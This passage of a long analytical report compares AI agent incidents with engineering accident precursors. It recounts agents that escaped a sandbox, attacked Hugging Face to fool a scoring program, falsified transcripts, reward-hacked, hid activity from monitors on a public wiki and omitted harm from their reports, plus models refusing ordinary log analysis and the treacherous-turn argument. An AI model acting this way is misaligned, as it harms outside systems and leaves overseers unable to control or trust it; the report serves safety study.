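The investigators also could not read all the material themselves in the time they had. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 194 hours to read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours, and many of the transcripts were far longer than the messages. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out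 that the model had misled them.

The falsified records were mostly easy to spot. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and the cases the investigators found were small tests of the method. A skillful falsification would be harder to detect, so 7 percent is a minimum. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and neither report explains how both statements can be true. An aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder, but investigators of AI incidents may have to check whether the agents changed the evidence.

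### Why the agents attacked

The outside investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the answers, so they did not simply submit them. OpenAI's first public explanation was that the models had been looking for the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym."

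OpenAI's scoring program did not make that check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted the answers they had on the first night and received full marks.

The blog post lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. The evidence about impossible tasks is the clearest. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. One can compare the two groups as follows:

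Unsolved tasks: 93% of discussed tasks ÷ 198 = 0.47% per task

Other tasks: 7% of discussed tasks ÷ 700 = 0.01% per task

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to appear on the board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to end up there.

OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received the reward. Another agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, which the site did not allow. It gave itself control of the underlying computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. These rewards reinforced the cheating, just as thumbs-up ratings had reinforced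 ChatGPT's flattery of its users.

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of past runs. It found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents had probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, had risen sharply. OpenAI could have treated these trends as warnings if it had measured them during training.

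The individual elements of the incident were not rare, although the technical report attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The scale of the incident was unusual, and OpenAI had found nothing else as severe by September.

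### OpenAI's claim about its normal safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have flagged what the agents were doing. In experiments after the incident, models given the instructions and software that customers use tried to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often on the same test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also monitors chains of thought for misbehavior, but it had not run those monitors on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

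These claims are plausible and give customers some reassurance about the products, but they are weaker evidence that the intrusion would not have happened. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them after learning what the agents had done. A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven if each agent decided independently, but these agents did not. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into a server, and the others copied it.

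An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. In the most severe cases, OpenAI now requires responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This change may matter more than the better monitoring, because it reverses the burden of proof. Before July, anyone who wanted to stop a test had to show that it was dangerous. NASA's managers had put the same burden on Columbia's engineers.

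A company also has a reason to turn some safeguards off during testing. If OpenAI wants to know the most a model can do, it will have to keep running such tests without those safeguards and rely on the sandbox to contain the agents. It has therefore tightened the sandboxes and restricted their internet access.

Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less useful. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. But when the company released its next major model, Astra, OpenAI's own evaluations showed that Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior than earlier models' did, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

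### Critics of the investigation

Several critics thought the outside review was too limited. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the review to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage had been destroyed, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope." David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider how much they can criticize the companies before losing it.

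Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of these limits themselves. They also reported that they had returned twice, at OpenAI's invitation, to look at more data, and that this had substantially deepened their understanding. They considered the arrangement an excellent precedent. The critics and the investigators agree on what the review left out, and disagree mainly about whether a limited review is a good start or a substitute for a proper one.

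METR had already proposed a fuller kind of investigation, in which outsiders would look for the root cause of a serious case of misalignment as well as reconstruct events. They would ask how the behavior arose in training, how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. None of these questions was within the scope of the July investigation, so the finding that training had rewarded cheating relies on OpenAI's own account.

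Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency." He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report and the outside review provided some of the details he asked for, but Forlini noted that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

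### The German wiki and other companies' disclosures

On September 4, four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described another message board that OpenAI's agents had used. Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were taking a web research test and discovered that they could edit public wikis. On one little-used German programming site, they made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, trading tips on cheating and hiding their behavior from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent directed the others to a backup page.

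The activity stopped abruptly after someone visited the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not disclose when it had found out. If it knew before July 7, the wiki was another warning that agents would set up message boards where they could. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more outside sites, including one that a high school chemistry teacher had set up in 2008.

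In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions of this general kind by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the attempts testers reported were unsuccessful. These disclosures make it hard to blame the July intrusion entirely on one unusual research model, but they do not show how often such incidents happen. Companies searched their records much harder after July, which would have raised the count even if the models had not changed.

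### Notices, pauses and legal duties

OpenAI began publishing notices about its models' misbehavior. On July 20, the day it connected its agents with the attack, it posted *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how a different model, built for long tasks, had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not covered. In that case, OpenAI did act on the warning. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

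OpenAI also kept a running page of updates from July to September, titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It acknowledged there that it had at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem, which may help explain the weak response to the earlier signals. A security team finds the flaw an intruder used and closes it, as the responders did on July 5, but if the cause is the model's own behavior, the model will look for another flaw.

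In its August 26 blog post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," a term in AI safety writing for a limited but alarming incident that could prompt action before a catastrophe. By then the company had quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The pause in training Astra lasted two weeks, according to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted on the blog thezvi. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. NASA and the FAA had let their fleets keep flying after a warning, so even a short pause is a notable difference, but OpenAI had not paused after any of the three signals before the intrusion.

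It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, argued that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but did not say when. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior and promised to publish a framework within weeks. Johnston objected that the framework would be voluntary.

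American officials had started their own inquiries. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, complained that OpenAI had refused to tell him and Casar whether it knew of similar cases. He promised hearings if his party won the House in November.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

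On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It did not say what the violations were or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on October 9, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

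The three disputed this in a joint letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Wang wrote that the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three also denied leaking the concerns about how difficult Astra was to monitor that had appeared in the press in September.

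Outsiders cannot judge who is right while the details of the alleged violations remain private. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, even safety staff. But the dismissals could still discourage other employees from reporting what they see. OpenAI's staff may now fear losing their jobs if they speak to outside investigators, much as pilots once feared losing their licenses. In their letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

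## Where the AI incidents match the engineering precursors and where they differ

OpenAI's staff had warnings from their own company's network before the Hugging Face intrusion. Their situation was closer to that of NASA's managers before Columbia than to that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no warning. The table applies the five conditions from precursor analysis to the shuttle, the 737 MAX and the four sets of AI incidents. Each entry covers only whether the earlier event was a sign that the same failure would happen again.

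| Earlier and later events | Same mechanism? | System unchanged? | Remaining steps known? | Exposures counted? | Did someone able to halt it know in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam losses, then Columbia | Yes: the same ramp shed foam | Mostly: redesigned ramps still shed | Partly: NASA had studied tiles, but not foam hitting carbon panels | Yes: flights, though many lacked usable film | Yes: NASA's managers |
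| Lion Air, then Ethiopian Airlines | Yes: one bad sensor set off MCAS | Mostly: same software, new instructions for pilots | Yes: Boeing had listed them | Yes: aircraft in service | Yes: the FAA |
| Williston, then Delray Beach | Yes: a crossing truck and an inattentive driver | Partly: new cameras and software, but still usable on such roads | Yes: neither car nor driver brakes | No: Tesla published miles, not encounters with trucks | Yes: Tesla and NHTSA |
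| Flattering ChatGPT update, then the Soelberg and Adams deaths | Disputed in court | Partly: OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o | Partly: nobody knows how often flattery ends in harm | Partly: OpenAI can estimate users in distress | Yes: OpenAI, within days |
| Replit deletion, then deletions by other agents | Broadly: nothing outside the model stopped the command | Varies: Replit changed its product, but the later cases involved others | Yes: one command and no backup | No: companies publish no rate | Partly: each company could halt only its own agents |
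| OpenAI's early signals, then Hugging Face | Yes: a message board on a shared service | Mostly: staff fixed one flaw, not the agents' behavior | No: OpenAI says staff did not grasp what the board implied | Not at the time: OpenAI measured the trends afterward | Partly: on-call staff knew of the board, but response leaders did not |

The Davis-Besse warning led to no order or advice before Three Mile Island. In most of the later cases, someone who could have halted operation knew about the earlier event, but the failure still recurred. NASA's managers had film of the foam, and the FAA had an estimate of further crashes. Someone who can halt operation therefore has to both learn of a precursor and understand what could happen next.

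How well the Replit case fits depends on how one describes the mechanism. "An agent deleted data" could describe an error involving a wrong folder or one involving a missing file, and these need different repairs. *ProbeAgent* (2026) offers a way to test such descriptions. After an agent fails, the method runs it on at least three new tasks in which the same error could occur but other details differ. The error counts as a habit of the agent if it recurs in two-thirds or more of the tasks, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs.

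### Repairs that left the cause in place

The engineering and AI cases are most alike where a repair corrected a detail of the last event but did not address its cause. NASA's engineers vented the foam, but it came off again. Tesla tightened its warnings but still allowed Autopilot on roads that trucks cross. OpenAI fixed one flaw in its shared service, but an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service in less than two days.

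*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in experiments. The researchers rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline tests and added defenses taken from the reports or the vendors' fixes. With limits on the agents' tools, such as lists of forbidden actions or caps on spending, agents caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4 percent). The researchers then wrote variants to get around some of these limits, often by changing only the form of the harmful action, and agents caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (28 percent). The two groups are not identical, because only some of the tests had variants, but the difference is large.

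Another common repair is to give new instructions. The FAA sent pilots a new procedure, and Lemkin declared a code freeze. Wang and colleagues tried restating the rule in the user's message, using the tests that each model failed most often. Without the restatement, models caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of sessions, depending on the model. With it, they did so in 67 to 80 percent. A note that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. When the note followed every tool output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, although the worst of the other models still did so in 62 percent. Endsley had criticized the FAA's directive to pilots for leaving out the same kind of explanation.

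Requiring a simulated user to approve actions prevented the harm in all 135 sessions across five models, but it also prevented some useful work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with the approval requirement, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defense.

People also misread warnings in similar ways. The signal at Three Mile Island usually meant too much water, and the one at OpenAI usually meant that a hacking test was working as planned. People who see such a signal need a second check that can rule out the usual explanation, such as whether the pressure was falling at Three Mile Island or what the agents were scanning at OpenAI.

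### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in an essay that AI companies were repeating the process Vaughan had described at NASA. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes the essay's main passages.

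According to this argument, models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved, but companies increasingly let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong. Companies then relax their precautions or drop human review because "it worked last time," and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

The incident record supports part of this. Companies do seem to have trusted agents with more than they could handle safely, but the known harm has come mostly from ordinary mistakes. Of the 199 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues analyzed, 72 caused harm in real use. Sixty-two of those 72 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injection. Willison worried that nobody would care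 about prompt injection until it caused a headline-grabbing loss. The low count of harmful prompt injections could also mean that victims have not noticed or reported attacks.

Rehberger's argument requires more than a series of risky decisions. Under normalization of deviance, people stop seeing a departure from the standard as a departure, whereas someone who acts on weak evidence may still know perfectly well what the standard is. By this test, the cases differ:

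- **The ChatGPT update.** OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against good scores and made the wrong choice. Nothing it has published describes a series of similar warnings that it had learned to ignore.
- **The 737 MAX.** The FAA had not stopped seeing the danger either. Its own analysis predicted more crashes, and it gambled that pilots would cope until the software was ready.
- **Autopilot.** Tesla's manual described one kind of road, and its software allowed others. This gap lasted for years, and Tesla defended it with safe mileage, but it was there from the start and did not grow through a series of exceptions.
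- **The OpenAI agents.** The agents were supposed to be isolated, and they broke that rule in May, June and July while training or testing went on. This looks most like the foam. But the leaders of the July response had not heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

Rehberger may still be right about what happens inside AI companies. The Columbia investigators could trace how NASA's language changed over two decades of readiness reviews, but outsiders have no comparable record for any AI company. A useful record would include how a company classified each sandbox escape, or what share of its agents' actions needed human approval each year.

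Better tests help a company that acts on weak evidence. They help less when staff have come to see a deviation as normal, because the staff will see the new results as normal too. A company with this second problem needs someone who still compares its practice with the original standard and has the authority to stop work.

### Why AI incidents are harder to rate

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology. Hatz replies that the differences are also informative, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

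The difference in scope is a serious obstacle for precursor analysis. The NRC's analysts have one main outcome to prevent, core damage, and a model of the paths that lead to it. An AI agent can cause many kinds of harm, such as deleting a database, publishing private files or sending money to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents by setting and cause into 38 classes, which they consider a minimum, and 14 of those classes contained a single incident. One event is too few to estimate a rate, and nobody has a fault model for AI agents that could be used to calculate the conditional probability of disaster.

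One can still write down what such a model would need. For data loss, a simple version is:

expected accidents = agent runs × share of runs with the hazard × chance that the agent triggers it × chance that the loss is permanent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make a million runs. In one run in 1,000, the agent has access to a live database it could mistake for a test copy, and it wipes the database in 20 percent of those runs. One database in ten has no backup. The expected number of permanent losses is then 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 20. Experiments can estimate the 20 percent, but the other numbers have to come from AI companies and their customers, which rarely publish them.

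Models also change faster than aircraft. OpenAI replaced its main reasoning model several times between August 2025 and March 2026, so a warning about one version may be out of date by the time anyone investigates it. Some incidents in the study by Wang and colleagues had apparently become outdated this way, because only older or weaker models repeated them.

But a new model may not remove the danger. When Wang and colleagues compared five current models, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2 percent. All five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 tests, and none caused harm in 51. A company that replaces the model but keeps the same permissions may therefore be repeating what Tesla did with its cameras. The 2 percent probably understates how much models can matter, since all five were current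 at the same time.

Unlike foam, agents can also tamper with the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever those agents explained this in their reasoning, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But a falsified transcript can still mislead an investigator who relies on it.

An agent's report can mislead even without tampering. In 77 of 136 sessions where Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. The agent may not have detected the harm in some of these sessions. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having a program check the files, databases and sent messages after each session. AI companies could similarly keep logs where the agent cannot write to them.

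### Running an incident again

The greatest advantage AI investigators have over aviation investigators is that they can come close to repeating an incident with one condition changed. They can give an AI agent clearer instructions and see whether it still fails, whereas nobody could fly Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 again with a clearer manual to see whether the crew would survive.

Wang and colleagues built two versions of each incident. For Replit, the software tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Everything else stayed the same, including the code freeze. Five models worked on each version three times. They wiped the live data in about half of the 15 sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 where the tests used the temporary one. This is good evidence that running the tests on the live database was dangerous,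 and it doesn't depend on the original agent's confession.

Across all 108 tests, the models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent when the suspected cause was missing. Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced 89 percent of the incidents they attempted, but that figure includes later attempts:

| How the harm was reproduced | Tests |
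|---|---|
| By at least one of the five current models, at the first attempt | 57 |
| Only by an older or weaker model | 23 |
| After changes such as more time or missing product details | 16 |
| Not reproduced | 12 |

The result of 57 out of 108, or 53 percent, is more relevant to whether the same failure could happen today.

The researchers could also stop a harmful session just before the mistake, change one thing and let the model choose again. They did this for 208 sessions, and in 118 of them at least one change removed the harm. Usually the user's task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard.

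They also rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for the key, the first within about a minute. When the file mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In a separate run that prohibited messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted. The experiment supports OpenAI's finding that impossible tasks led agents to use the board. It did not reproduce the escape from the sandbox or the attack.

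A rebuilt incident depends on the accuracy and detail of the original report, and many news reports omit the model's name, the earlier conversation or how the product displays its output. When another AI model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. Tests in a simulation may also misjudge how often a real product causes harm. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, repeated only one of ten data-related incidents, and in the Replit test both asked for permission first.

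Outsiders often cannot rerun the most important incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the outside investigators that even its own researchers could not run the research model that did most of the hacking.

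### Searching the records and withdrawing a model

AI companies keep far more written records than any airline could. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked with 1.2 million message board entries. To check for important gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but many transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. The Columbia investigators, by comparison, had no usable picture of the left bipod ramp for more than a third of the shuttle's flights.

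Relying on AI to read such records creates its own problems. Wijk and colleagues found that the model they used often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

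A developer can also withdraw a model much faster than an airline can repair its fleet. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT in about 24 hours. In June 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and Anthropic restored it with a filter against one hacking technique. At the crash rate the FAA estimated for the 737 MAX, repairing the fleet in one day instead of seven months would have cut the expected number of crashes before the repair from 0.024 to about 0.0001. Open-weight models are an exception because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

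### Predicting failures before release

A developer could avoid waiting for incidents if tests predicted how often a new model would fail in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI and described it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers ran the same count on real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

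When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right in seven of those cases.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. That is disappointing for the method, but it also suggests that a model's record can be a useful guide to its successor's behavior.

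The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between their simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

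Models can often recognize a test, and using real conversations also solves this problem. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of either real or simulated conversations. Recognizing a test can change a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war. Telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating by 13 points out of 100, and every model's rating fell.

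Researchers have compared few other safety tests with real use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests how models behave under pressure but leaves the comparison with incident reports to future work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that companies' usage data cannot provide this comparison, because clicks, retention and completed tasks do not measure whether a system is safe for its users.

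Simulations also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such failures from a small test. They measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a safe one. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests, and extended the trend. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. An invented example in which that factor is 3/4 shows how it works:

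| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or about 1 in 50 | Extrapolated |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is coarse, but so are the NRC's precursor categories, which are at least a factor of ten apart. The method has been tested mainly on single answers from models that are now old, and it assumes that real requests resemble those in the test. That assumption would not have held for OpenAI's agents, which found a message board halfway through a task and began to take requests from one another.

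## Whether known incidents can warn of a failure of a new kind

Jones and colleagues made their forecasts by extending a trend in one kind of failure, but a new kind of failure has no past trend. An earlier incident of a different kind can warn of it only if the two have something else in common. After engineering disasters, investigators often conclude that the common factor was the organization. NASA is the usual example because it lost two space shuttles to failures of unrelated parts.

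### Challenger's seals and Columbia's foam

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two boosters were stacks of steel segments filled with solid fuel, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas escaped through one of these joints.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) traced the booster joint's problems back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design, and a January 1978 memo warned of "catastrophic failure." On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring that it should not have reached. The booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, later calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and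 an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still held in the laboratory. NASA accepted this as a safety margin and kept flying.

Cold makes rubber stiffer, so the rings sealed more slowly. In the Rogers Commission's table of flights, all four launches with joints below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had signs of hot gas reaching the rings between segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA recovered. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, and the coldest on any earlier launch had been at 53. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay the night before the launch, but they could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and managers overruled them. According to the Commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections or the recent damage.

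The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had handled foam much as it had handled the booster problem before Challenger, with normalization of deviance in both cases. Before each disaster, launch schedules were tight, safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check, and reports of problems lost detail as they moved up to management. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failure behind Challenger. It also found that the booster engineers had documented their growing concern, but that nobody had left a similar record about foam.

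People could have learned from the O-rings that NASA was capable of treating a violated requirement as routine. That made a second disaster more likely, but nobody could have predicted from the O-rings that foam would cause it by breaking a wing panel. But NASA didn't handle every hazard this way. When it found wiring faults and cracked metal parts that could clearly end a mission, it stopped launching, sometimes for months.

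### Boeing's door plug

Boeing's best-known failure after the two 737 MAX crashes also had a different physical cause. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet, a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

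The NTSB found that four bolts were missing from the door plug. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody recorded this or checked that the bolts had been put back. The plug then moved gradually upward over 154 flights. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and faulted the FAA for not making the company correct repeated lapses.

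The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 involved a flawed design, the flight-control software MCAS, while the door plug that blew out in January 2024 was missing bolts because of an assembly error. The crashes therefore gave no specific warning of the blowout. They did prompt Congress to order an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers did most of their work before the blowout and reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees had very different views of safety at the company.

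A closer warning came in June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, urged the head of the 737 program to halt the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning concerned the same factory and the same kind of error. Managers may therefore have ignored a more ordinary precursor, although in retrospect it looks as if one hazard predicted another.

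### How hindsight strengthens the connection

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the war had ended and asked them to judge how likely that outcome had been from the earlier facts alone. They still rated it as more likely than other readers did.

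Accident investigations also have a selection problem, because nobody appoints a commission to study a company that cut its safety staff and then had no disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies run hazardous technology and 400 of them have weak safety offices. Over ten years, 12 of those 400 (3 percent) have a disaster, as do 6 of the other 600 (1 percent). Investigators would find a weak safety office at two-thirds of the companies that had disasters, and they would be right that it tripled the risk. But 388 of the 400 companies with weak safety offices would have had no disaster.

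According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission considered Challenger a "predictable accident." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Board was more cautious, replying that this comparison was possible only in hindsight because people at NASA did not think they were risking a crew. Several good flights usually followed each bad one, so the signals were mixed.

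Warnings that people write down beforehand are better evidence than warnings they identify afterward. In 1999 an independent team told NASA that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle in the usual sense and that NASA should still treat it as experimental. The team was right, but nobody could have used such a general warning to decide which flight to stop.

The same limit applies to AI companies. If a company has ignored its testers or misread a sandbox escape, a regulator has good reason to inspect it more often, but can't predict from those mistakes what will fail next.

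### Why the worst failures might come without warning

Unlike foam falling off a tank, an AI system might behave well because it is being watched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they could otherwise change it or shut it down. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to succeed against them. Bostrom imagined this happening after years in which AI accidents became rarer as systems became smarter, leading people to associate intelligence with safety.

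The argument has five premises:

1. The system has aims that conflict with its developers' and extend beyond its current task.
2. It understands that revealing these aims would lead people to correct it.
3. It is willing to wait.
4. It can hide its aims from everyone who tests it, including people who read its reasoning.
5. It will eventually be able to overpower the people who control it, and it can tell when.

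How much a good record should reassure people depends heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is hiding such aims, and the model then passes 1,000 independent tests. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance that a model with hidden aims reveals them in any one test | Chance that the model has hidden aims after 1,000 clean tests |
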